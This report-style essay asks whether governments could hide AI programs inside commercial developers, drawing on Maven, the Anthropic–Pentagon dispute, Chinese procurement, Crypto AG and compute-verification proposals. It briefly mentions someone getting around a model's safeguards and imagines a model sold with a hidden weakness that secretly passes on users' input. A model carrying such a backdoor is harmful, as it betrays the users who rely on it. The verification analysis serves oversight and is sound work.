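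Google employees learned of the work and argued about it on internal mailing lists, and the technology site Gizmodo published the story on 6 March 2018. Several thousand employees signed a letter asking Google to leave the project, and about a dozen resigned. Google answered that the software was for "non-offensive uses" and only flagged images for people to review. On 1 June it told staff that it would not renew the contract, and a week later it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Google dropped that promise in February 2025.

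Google's Maven contract became public in March 2018. For the six months before that, the project had been announced but Google's role in it was undisclosed, which does not fit any of the four steps neatly. The work was also a small-scale case of direction, because Google was adapting software to a task the military had set.

Google's role in Maven stayed secret for six months, a much shorter time than Dimona or Biopreparat. Google's staff could read about one another's projects, many of them had joined a company they did not think of as a military supplier, and those who talked risked their jobs but not their lives. The Pentagon continued Maven with other companies.

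### Claude and the Pentagon

The Defense Department began using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, in 2024, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract was public, but some of the work took place on classified networks, where outsiders could not see how Claude was being used.

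The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over the terms for using Claude. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either, but it objected to a supplier having a veto.

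In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly that the Pentagon had threatened both to label the company a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for steering industry in emergencies, to force it to remove the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the Pentagon was treating Claude as a danger in the first threat and as essential in the second.

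The threat to make Anthropic retrain a model so that it no longer refused certain military tasks mattered more to the question of who directs development, because the government would have been deciding what the company built. The government carried out its other threat instead. On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth determined that buying from Anthropic was a supply-chain risk. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

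Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had issued the designations under two laws. In August a San Francisco judge struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business, many times the value of the contract.

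The company then asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, Constantin (2026) reported in October in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would rehear the case.

Meanwhile President Trump had made the Pentagon's position general policy. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, he told agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company could disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without government approval. He also told them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*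 notes that most observers took the memorandum as a response to the Anthropic dispute.

Other parts of the memorandum come closer to state direction. Agencies may have commercial models customized, or develop their own where a commercial product is unsuitable. They are also to help willing companies vet staff and protect data centers, with the stated aim of keeping rivals from stealing American technology. Such theft is a real problem, but background checks and guarded buildings look much the same from outside whether they are meant to stop theft or hide a program. Trump also ordered a classified annex, so outsiders do not know the whole policy.

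The most secretive work known involves the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying service. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* mentions June 2026 reports that the NSA was using Anthropic's most capable model, Mythos, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, and that Anthropic had placed engineers inside the agency. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which had declared Anthropic a risk three months earlier.

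That work belongs on the second step because it is a classified arrangement known to exist. The engineers were apparently helping the NSA use a model that Anthropic already had. If they also passed the agency's requests to the people training the next model, the agency would have some say in what Anthropic built, but there is no public evidence on whether they did.

### Early access and the order to withdraw two models

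Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking and lets the director of the NSA decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose. Trump expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing.

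The government had tested commercial models before. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes earlier agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave a civilian standards agency access to major models before and after release. The new arrangement put an intelligence agency in charge of the threshold. The report also warns that participating companies might face more probing questions about how they designed and trained their models.

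Ten days after the order, the government stopped relying on voluntary cooperation. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive to cut off all foreign nationals, wherever they were and including its own employees, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company shut the models off for every customer to be sure of complying. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the letter gave no details of the security concern. According to the statement, the company understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, but the demonstration it had seen uncovered only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

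The Cairo Review article adds that, according to public reporting, Amazon's cloud business had alerted officials to the problem. A company that rents computers to an AI developer may therefore learn things about the developer that the public does not, and pass them on to officials.

A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), but the government did not publish it. The legal basis is doubtful. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the export rules are a strained fit, partly because in May 2025 the Commerce Department had rescinded the rule that would have put models on the control list. Access to Mythos returned on 1 July.

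This is the clearest American case of compelled cooperation, and the public knew about it within hours because Anthropic announced it. But the order required the company to stop supplying something rather than to build something. An order to build would probably come with a duty of silence, so this case is weak evidence of how quickly the public would learn of such an order.

OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request, without waiting for such a letter. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company also said that government vetting of who gets a new model should not become the norm.

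The administration finished the voluntary testing framework at the end of July and briefed the main companies on 4 August. They agreed to it, but the public has never seen the text. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported some of the contents, citing people familiar with the process. The framework apparently covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but doesn't clearly define either condition. It leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. During the review, the company's own employees would have limited access to the model.

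The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key records, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that, in a letter of 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records in full. They came to 60 pages and included the seven-page framework. One of the exemptions the government claimed for the framework covers classified information.

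Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress article that these measures add up to a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), published in *Lawfare*, makes a similar case and lists basic matters that remain unknown, such as which models the framework covers and who may read it. Conner, a critic of the administration, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The sequence of events supports his main point, because after 12 June any developer that received a government "request" knew what could follow a refusal.

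Even so, controlling when a company releases a model is different from controlling what the model is for. No public evidence suggests that officials have used the reviews to ask for new military abilities, but outsiders cannot rule out a provision for such requests while the text stays secret.

### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese government's public policy of getting the armed forces and the civilian economy to share technology, people and facilities. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015, and in 2017 he took charge of a new commission to oversee it. State-owned conglomerates had long dominated Chinese defense work, and the policy was partly an attempt to bring in private firms with better technology. Universities and companies can bid for military contracts, and military research can move into civilian products.

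*Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), by Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, argues that much of the strategy was still an aspiration, held back by bureaucracy and by the privileges of the state conglomerates. Kania and Laskai were disputing American officials, who often describe the strategy as if it gave the Chinese army whatever any Chinese company has.

The Chinese government has strong powers to compel companies. A 2017 law requires organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and companies must register their AI models with regulators before offering them to the public. The 2017 law would allow Beijing to demand an AI company's help in secret, but its existence is not evidence that Beijing has done so.

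### What the procurement records show

The Chinese army publishes many of its purchase notices, and researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have twice searched them for AI contracts. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy reviewed more than 66,000 records from 2020 and found 343 such contracts with 273 suppliers. Most of the suppliers were private companies, and only about 8 percent were on American export-control lists. Roughly a third of the contracts were for autonomous vehicles.

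The second study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), covered 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou found 1,560 different winners. The old state defense companies and institutes still led, but many of the rest were younger private firms and civilian universities. Military-civil fusion had therefore made some progress since Kania and Laskai wrote.

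These records are good evidence that the Chinese army buys AI from commercial suppliers, but they leave out secret purchases, so they are of little use for finding a concealed program. Most of the suppliers sell products such as drones and image-analysis software, and don't develop large general-purpose models as OpenAI and DeepSeek do.

A tender that names a large model may show only that the army uses the model. Reuters counted about a dozen military tenders in 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Both companies publish open-weight models, which an army can download without asking them. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had downloaded Llama, a model from the American company Meta, and adapted it for military intelligence work. Meta said this broke its terms of use. A tender that mentions DeepSeek is no better evidence that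 DeepSeek works for the Chinese army than the adaptation of Llama is that Meta does.

### Allegations against named companies

American officials say that several Chinese developers do more than publish models that the army happens to use.

| Company | American allegation | The company's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Its AI research helps to modernize the Chinese military (Commerce Department, January 2025) | The decision lacks a factual basis |
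| Tencent | It is a "Chinese military company" (Defense Department, January 2025) | The listing is a mistake, and it is not a military supplier |
| DeepSeek | It willingly supports military and intelligence operations (senior official, June 2025) | No response to Reuters, which reported the claim |
| Alibaba | It helps the military with operations against American targets (White House memo, November 2025) | "Completely false" |

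The claim about DeepSeek is the most relevant here because the official told Reuters that the company's support went beyond making its models available. If that is true, DeepSeek has at least an undisclosed contract. But the official was anonymous and gave no details that an outsider could check. The *Financial Times* reported the Alibaba memo, which relied on declassified intelligence, but said it could not verify the claims.

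The denials are also weak evidence, because a company would deny doing secret work for the army whether or not it had done any.

The Defense Department's label is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the legal definition is broad enough to include firms with research ties to certain government bodies. In 2021 a judge blocked an earlier listing of the phone maker Xiaomi. The department's evidence had included Xiaomi's investments in AI and 5G and an award its founder had received from a Chinese ministry. But in 2025 another judge upheld the department's listing of Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars.

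### Market competition or state direction

The Cairo Review article argues that China steers its AI companies without running them. It says the industry depends on private firms, young engineers and intense competition, which a government takeover would damage. It adds that Beijing has less need to take over a company because it can influence one through computing power, procurement, standards and registration. The article also finds "no evidence" that Chinese AI labs have been deeply involved in the military-industrial complex, in contrast to Anthropic and OpenAI.

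That claim is defensible if "AI labs" means the developers of large models and if anonymous official statements do not count as evidence. It would be wrong about Chinese AI companies in general, because the CSET data includes hundreds of private suppliers. The comparison also favors China somewhat, because American reporters, courts and employees reveal facts about American companies that might stay hidden if the companies were Chinese.

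Chinese and American analysts tend to read each other's arrangements as proof of militarization. According to the article, Chinese analysts see the engineers at the NSA as a sign that Washington will not let private values override security claims. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes Trump's memorandum as an attempt to redefine the government's relationship with AI companies. American analysts often regard Chinese labs as effectively nationalized.

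The commercial history suggests that Chinese developers build most of their products for the market. A hedge fund, High-Flyer, financed DeepSeek. When DeepSeek cut its prices in May 2024, Alibaba, Baidu and others soon cut theirs, as competitors would. Releasing model weights publicly would also be an odd way to run a secret military project, although a company could publish one model and keep another for the army.

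The best public example of Beijing influencing how a large model gets built involves DeepSeek's choice of chips. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had encouraged the company to train its next model on Huawei's processors instead of Nvidia's, to reduce China's dependence on American suppliers. The training runs kept failing, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

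## Could a state AI program be hidden inside a commercial developer?

A government could probably hide a small AI program inside a commercial developer for years if the company's leaders cooperated. The CIA did something similar with Crypto AG, a Swiss cipher company it secretly owned from 1970 to 2018, at first jointly with West German intelligence. A large program would be much harder to hide, at least in a country where researchers can quit and talk to reporters.

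### What a developer already has

Iraq had to pretend that its hospitals needed 39 tons of growth medium. An AI developer would need no cover story to hide a state capability program, because the program would require what the developer already seeks in its ordinary business: as many advanced chips as it can buy, huge supplies of electricity, scarce researchers and secrecy from rivals.

The work would look the same too. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) examines how well an outsider could tell civilian from military use at each stage of making a foundation model, a large model that can serve as the basis for many products. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, takes this idea, called distinguishability, from Vaynman and Volpe.

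A developer first pre-trains the model on an enormous amount of general data, much of it from the internet. This takes most of the computing power and gives the model broad knowledge that is useful to anyone. The developer then fine-tunes it on a much smaller set of data to improve particular skills. For example, a model that recognizes objects in general could learn from satellite images to spot an enemy's missiles on the move. Because fine-tuning is cheap, a developer could build a model for ordinary customers and then convert a copy for an army.

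Hickey rates the distinguishability of a model's training data as low and that of its algorithms as very low, because developers guard the details as trade secrets. Computing power is slightly more distinguishable, because training a leading model uses so much electricity and water, and gives off so much heat, that satellites and other sensors might detect it. But observers would learn only that someone was training a model, not for whom. The finished model is also a fairly small file, so someone could copy it to an intelligence agency without outsiders noticing.

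Only military hardware gets a high rating, because foreign observers can watch an army test a drone or deploy a missile battery. Watching hardware does not help much in finding the programs a state would most want to hide, because a model that breaks into computer networks, reads intercepted messages or helps design weapons never has to appear on a test range.

Hickey is more hopeful about chips, arguing that armed forces often need them to be durable and secure more than fast. That may be true of a chip inside a missile, but a hidden program in a commercial data center would use the same chips as everyone else there. Hickey concedes that intelligence processing and military research could run on ordinary chips.

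### Models that outsiders have not seen

Outsiders cannot judge a developer's capabilities by the models it sells. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers by a model it had not released (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model had tried about 4,000 problems, and most of the results took an average of about three hours of computing at the level of OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro service.

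OpenAI also showed work by unreleased models on other occasions. In August, its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credited ten results to an internal version of the company's next major model. The same year, OpenAI announced that another internal model had disproved a long-standing conjecture in geometry.

In each case the public learned what the model could do because OpenAI wanted people to know. If OpenAI had spent those hours using the same model to look for weaknesses in foreign software, nobody outside the company would have seen any difference. Developers also have good commercial reasons to hold a model back, such as safety testing or the cost of running it, so an unreleased model is no sign of a state program. For the same reason, a model built for a government would not stand out among a developer's other unreleased models.

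Employees of an AI developer know more about its capabilities than the public does, but not everything. In July 2025 an OpenAI model reached gold-medal level on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. An OpenAI researcher, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, wrote that people at a leading developer "usually know where frontier capabilities are months before anyone else", but that this result had surprised many colleagues too. They were surprised because the methods were new, and nobody had set out to deceive them. If a small team can surprise its colleagues without trying to, a team that wants to keep a secret might manage it for longer.

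### Why the secret might not last

The people who build leading models are hard to retain. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard, a former technical worker at a leading AI company, explains why. California does not enforce non-compete agreements, so researchers can freely move to a rival. Many of the most important researchers are already rich and care more about the company's mission than about making more money. Senior OpenAI employees founded Anthropic after leaving over disagreements about safety.

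In the essay's invented story, the American government forces a developer to build a military version of its model. Three or four key people leave within a month, and the rest work more slowly. Security clearances then divide the staff into groups that cannot talk freely to one another. By the time the government has control, the company has fallen behind its rivals. The coercion in this story is open, so people have something to protest against. A secret program might provoke nobody for years, but the first person to discover it could do far more damage by leaving.

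A developer's investors would also make a state program harder to hide. Leading developers have promised to buy computing, in some cases worth tens of billions of dollars, and they depend on raising more money to pay for it. Investors therefore want to know how much the chips are earning. A government could secretly pay for the computing it used, but the payments would have to pass through accounts that auditors examine.

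Rival companies learn a lot about one another by hiring each other's staff. A researcher who changes companies may keep the details confidential but still let slip that a whole team has started working in secret.

American journalists can also sue for government records. The news site The Intercept obtained records this way on military work by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, as Biddle (2026) describes in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. According to Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, the lawsuit revealed that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". This evidence is valuable because it concerns how a model should behave as well as who buys it. But the method is limited because the government can withhold classified records.

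Finally, a secret program would use computing power that produced nothing the public could see. Those chips would seem idle or wasted from outside, and analysts who follow the industry might ask what they were for. This scrutiny would probably expose a program that used half of a developer's chips, but not one that used 2 percent. In August 2026, according to SecurityWeek, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, for security reasons. Two weeks is about 4 percent of a year, so even a short pause can leave more computing power unused than a small hidden program would use.

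Most of these pressures are weaker in a closed state. Biopreparat's biologists could not resign and join a competitor, and few of them were cleared to know what their work was for. China is more open than the Soviet Union was, and has private AI companies that compete for staff and often publish their models. But a Chinese reporter cannot sue the army for its records, and an engineer who exposed a secret program would risk prison.

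A small team would also avoid many of the problems that jhallard describes. According to the essay, a model that a government obtains but does not update falls behind the best models within about three months. A secret team inside the developer could fine-tune each new commercial model. Hundreds of researchers would go on improving the general model, believing their work was commercial, while a few people with clearances adapted it. Investors would see almost nothing unusual in the accounts.

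The team would still need someone senior to approve its access to the models and chips. If the company's owners refused, the government would have to plant people there without the owners' knowledge, which is ordinary espionage and much harder to sustain. If the owners cooperated, or if the government secretly owned the company, most of the staff would never need to know about the program.

### Crypto AG

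Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, which used them to protect messages between their diplomats, soldiers and spies. Its owners rigged many of the machines so that American and West German intelligence could read the messages. The Washington Post and two broadcasters learned the full story from internal CIA and German histories. The Daily Herald carries the Post's account under the title *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*.

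The arrangement grew out of a friendship between Boris Hagelin, the company's founder, and an American codebreaker. Hagelin had supplied American troops with cipher machines during the Second World War. Over dinner in 1951, the two agreed that he would sell his best models only to countries that Washington approved. By 1967 the NSA had designed the entire inner workings of a new electronic model.

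Hagelin was nearly 80 by then, and the agencies worried about who would own the company after him. In June 1970 the CIA and West Germany's BND bought it for about $5.75 million. A law firm in Liechtenstein hid the purchase behind shell companies and shares that carried no owner's name. Only one member of the new board knew about the CIA.

The BND decided to leave in 1993 because it feared exposure, and the CIA bought its share. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* dates the CIA's sole ownership from 30 June 1994. The agency sold off the company's assets in 2018, ending 48 years of secret ownership, and the press published the story in February 2020.

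People suspected the truth for most of that time:

| When | Who was suspicious | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Peter Frutiger, an engineer who had repaired the weaknesses in Syria's machines | The chief executive fired him |
| 1977 | A former head of research, who told the Swiss police that American and German intelligence owned the company | Army specialists examined one machine and could neither prove nor disprove it |
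| From 1978 | Mengia Caflisch and Juerg Spoerndli, engineers who tested the machines | Managers discouraged their questions |
| 1982 | Argentina, after losing the Falklands War | The company blamed a different device, and Argentina kept buying |
| 1992 | Iran, which arrested the salesman Hans Buehler | Iran released him for $1 million and soon resumed its purchases |
| 1994–1995 | The Swiss police, after Buehler spoke to reporters | They questioned 21 people but could not find out who owned the company |

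GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of a Swiss parliamentary delegation that oversees the intelligence services, describes the police inquiries in detail. It does not name the former head of research, who may have been Frutiger. He gave the police an accurate account only seven years after the purchase. The army's specialists did not obtain a suitable machine from a neighboring country until 1982. They found that its circuits did not match its documentation, but an honest mistake could have caused that.

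The agencies had planned for inspections of this kind. According to the German history, they wanted weaknesses that were "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and that the company could explain as human error if someone found them. In 1979 they recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a respected Swedish mathematician, whose reputation discouraged the company's engineers from arguing with his designs.

The engineers were the hardest people to deceive. When the company hired Caflisch, NSA officials objected that she was "too bright to remain unwitting". She once designed a cipher that the NSA feared it could not break. Managers noticed only after the factory had built 50 machines with it, and they sold those machines to banks.

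Staff generally heard that the designs came from Siemens, a German company that advised Crypto AG. When this explanation no longer satisfied the research department, Crypto AG's chief executive told a few of its members that the company "was not entirely free to do what it wanted". They took this to mean that the German government was imposing limits, and seem to have stopped asking. Biopreparat's "closed legend" had worked the same way.

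A host country that discovers such an arrangement may keep it secret, as Switzerland's foreign intelligence service did. The service learned in the autumn of 1993 who owned Crypto AG. It kept this from the country's political leaders and from the police, who were trying to find out, because it wanted to use the weak machines itself. Swissinfo reports that Switzerland benefited from the intercepted messages, especially during a hostage crisis in Libya.

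Crypto AG shows that a government can secretly own a technology company for decades, even while engineers, customers and police suspect something. The case is much weaker evidence that a government could hide an AI program. Crypto AG had only about 250 employees in the mid-1970s, and a few people could weaken a machine by changing its cipher, without extra buildings or a secret workforce. The company also had no outside investors, and by the mid-1990s it was surviving on American government money, which shareholders in a normal company would have noticed.

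Crypto AG also did not have to keep up with the best technology in its field. Many customers kept using its old machines long after better products were available. A leading AI developer would lose customers much faster if secret work slowed it down.

A closer equivalent to Crypto AG in AI would be a developer that sold foreign governments a model with a hidden weakness, or secretly passed on what they typed into it. A company could do this without using many extra chips, so nobody would find it by looking for unexplained computing power. The Soviet Union and China protected themselves from Crypto AG by never buying its machines.

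### Mismatches to expect, and their innocent explanations

A program that trained or adapted models for a state might leave several mismatches, but ordinary developers already show most of them:

| Mismatch | What it might mean | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power without products or revenue to match | A government is using the rest | Long-term research, unreleased models, paused training or chips bought for future growth |
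| Staff with security clearances | Secret government work | Protection against foreign spies, or a classified contract that is already public knowledge |
| Isolated facilities | Work that other employees must not see | Keeping untested models away from the internet |
| Unexplained departures | Objections to secret work, or transfers into it | Better offers, private reasons or quarrels over ordinary business |
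| Missing publications | Results that a government has classified | Trade secrets |

Unused computing power is the most promising of these signs, but it would be harder to interpret than Iraq's growth medium. Nobody can calculate how much computing a research company needs, because it can always find another experiment to run.

A developer with no product attracts suspicion. *Dawn of the “national security” tier of AI*, a 2026 forum post, speculates that Safe Superintelligence, a company with a research office in Tel Aviv, is Israel's main source of insight into advanced AI. In a reply, another writer wonders whether the company, which had released no model, might be training a powerful one in secret. The only evidence of state work that either offers is the office's location and the lack of a product, which would both also fit a company that wants to finish its research before selling anything.

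Former intelligence officers are now common at the leading AI companies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have hired from American intelligence to protect themselves against foreign governments. The threat is real, so the precaution is sensible, but a person hired to keep spies out would also be well qualified to run a secret project.

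Isolation has become ordinary as well. After a series of safety incidents, OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it would cut off its most advanced models from the internet during training (Campbell 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). Its policy is to contain models in closed-off environments while they are still in research (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*). Even secret talks with officials have a public explanation. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August 2026 that the White House and AI companies were developing confidential safety measures.

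In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he concluded that they were working on a bomb. The missing papers stood out because physicists normally published their discoveries. Leading AI developers already keep their important methods secret, so an outsider would have trouble noticing if they started keeping secrets for a government.

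These signs therefore change the odds very little. Suppose every developer with a hidden state program employs former intelligence officers, and four in five of the others do too. Finding such officers at a developer would multiply the odds of a hidden program there by only 1.25. The signs also tend to occur together for innocent reasons. A company worried about spies may hire security specialists, seal off its laboratories and publish less in the same year, so these would not be three independent clues.

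Fine-tuning data would be better evidence because, as Hickey points out, it reveals more about a developer's aims than the general data used in pre-training. A large set of labeled pictures of missile launchers would be hard to explain if the developer claimed to be building a shopping assistant. But an outsider would need an employee's help or a right of inspection to see the data.

### Why hide something legal?

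Germany hid its submarines and Biopreparat hid its biological weapons because treaties banned them, but no treaty bans governments from building military AI. A government can also sign a classified contract with a developer and publicly acknowledge that it exists, or obtain a commercial model and adapt it in its own facilities. Both options are simpler than inventing a cover story, and neither exposes the company to a scandal.

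A government might still hide the work because it fears an attack. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) discusses what might happen as countries approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most important tasks at least as well as people. In it, Miles Brundage warns that a government might feel it had to strike first if it believed a rival was about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent. Karl Mueller lists hiding AGI facilities as one way to make such an attack less likely to succeed.

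James Fearon, writing in the same collection, thinks AGI is unlikely to enable a successful first strike on a nuclear power. He may be right, but Mueller replies that leaders' beliefs are what matter. Satellites would detect a commercial developer's giant data center, but the developer could still conceal why an enemy might want to bomb it.

Secrecy could also make an attack more likely. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger comes from a long period in which governments do not know what their rivals can do. A government that suspected every large developer of hiding a weapons program would see more potential threats.

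Access to chips is a more immediate motive for China. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to Chinese buyers, and a developer known to work for the Chinese army can expect closer scrutiny from foreign suppliers. Iraq's weapons buyers used civilian organizations to avoid similar scrutiny. But a civilian label is less useful when restrictions cover the whole country, as many American ones do.

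Some capabilities also work only while the target is unaware of them. In the 1980s, Crypto AG's machines at times accounted for about 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded, and the agency would have lost much of that if customers had known who owned the company. A model that finds weaknesses in a foreign country's software would present a similar problem, since the country would fix any weakness it knew about. An agency could keep this work secret under a classified contract. It would need to lie about the company itself only if it wanted foreigners to keep trusting the company's products.

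The American government can already get most of what it wants from developers through contracts, so its strongest reason to hide a program inside one would be to spy on the developer's foreign customers. China has a further reason, because it has trouble obtaining chips. Either government might also want to avoid staff protests like those at Google over Project Maven.

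## Proposed methods for finding hidden AI programs

A government could hide an AI program in a data center that nobody else knows about, or use part of a known data center for work that the owner does not disclose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, treats detecting these as two tasks that need separate checks.

Iran kept its Natanz nuclear plant secret, while Iraq hid nuclear work at Tuwaitha, a site inspectors regularly visited. A program using a commercial AI developer as civilian cover would be more like the one at Tuwaitha, since the developer's data centers are publicly known.

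Most researchers who have proposed methods for either task want to enforce a future treaty limiting AI development. No such treaty exists, so inspectors cannot yet demand any of the access described here.

### Searching for undeclared data centers

The world has about 20.2 million leading AI chips, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI used in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. It had located the buildings housing only 15 percent of all the chips, though it was looking only for large sites.

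Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after more research, and they treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit applies only to a program with its own secret supply of chips, because a chip that Epoch AI has traced to a commercial developer counts as accounted for, whatever the developer uses it for.

A data center's size mostly determines how easily an outsider could spot it. The usual unit of size is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts.

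| H100-equivalents | Power | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 megawatts | A very large site that would be difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers beside a fairly small building |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning on something the size of a shipping container |

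Cooling equipment is the best clue to a hidden data center. A building that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square meters, but in the United States just 3 percent of commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a tower on a small building stands out. An image-recognition program tested on satellite pictures found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

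Electricity records are less helpful because smelters, chip factories, cryptocurrency mines and large hospitals can also draw a steady 10 megawatts. An investigator with a utility's records would still have to visit or photograph the candidate sites. At 0.1 megawatts, the candidates include millions of ordinary commercial customers.

These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the building. If a government is trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders cannot rule out a secret facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

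In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) favor tracking chips over searching for buildings. A government could divide a large training run among many small, inconspicuous sites. But it would have trouble making leading chips in secret, because one company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced logic chips.

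Inspectors with access to data centers could start tracking chips immediately by counting them and installing cameras to check that no one removes any. Future chips might report their own locations by measuring how long signals take to reach servers around the world. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location, so this method would require more secure chips.

### Accounting for the work inside a known data center

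Nothing in AI works quite like the environmental sampling at Kalaye Electric, because a finished training run leaves no dust to wipe up. Inspectors would have to rely on records instead, and check them against something the developer could not easily falsify. The main proposal, called compute accounting, has four steps:

1. The developer logs every job its chips run and keeps the code, the data and some intermediate results.
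2. Inspectors choose some of the jobs and rerun parts of them on separate computers that both sides trust, to see whether they get the recorded results.
3. Power meters or other sensors provide an estimate of how much computing the chips did in total.
4. The inspectors subtract the jobs they have verified. If very little computing is left over, the developer could not have used it for a large undeclared project.

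This is similar to how UNSCOM compared Iraq's purchases of growth medium with what its hospitals used. The result depends heavily on how accurate the estimates are. If a developer uses one million H100-equivalents and outsiders can estimate that use only to within 10 percent, up to 100,000 could go unexplained.

A cluster that large would draw about 100 megawatts and be difficult to hide on its own site, but inside the developer's data centers it would fall within the margin of error of the inspectors' estimate. That estimate would have to be accurate to 1 percent to reduce the unexplained compute to 10,000 H100-equivalents.

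Rerunning a random sample of logged jobs could help inspectors find false entries, if a false entry always fails the test. If 2 percent of the logged jobs are false, checking 100 gives an 87 percent chance of catching at least one. If only one job in a thousand is false, the chance drops to about 10 percent, and inspectors would need to check about 2,300 jobs to raise it to 90 percent.

A hidden program might not need to falsify the technical details. A developer could accurately record that it fine-tuned a model on certain satellite pictures, but falsely name a mapping company as the customer. The inspectors would rerun the job and get the same model, which would confirm what the chips did but not whom the work was for.

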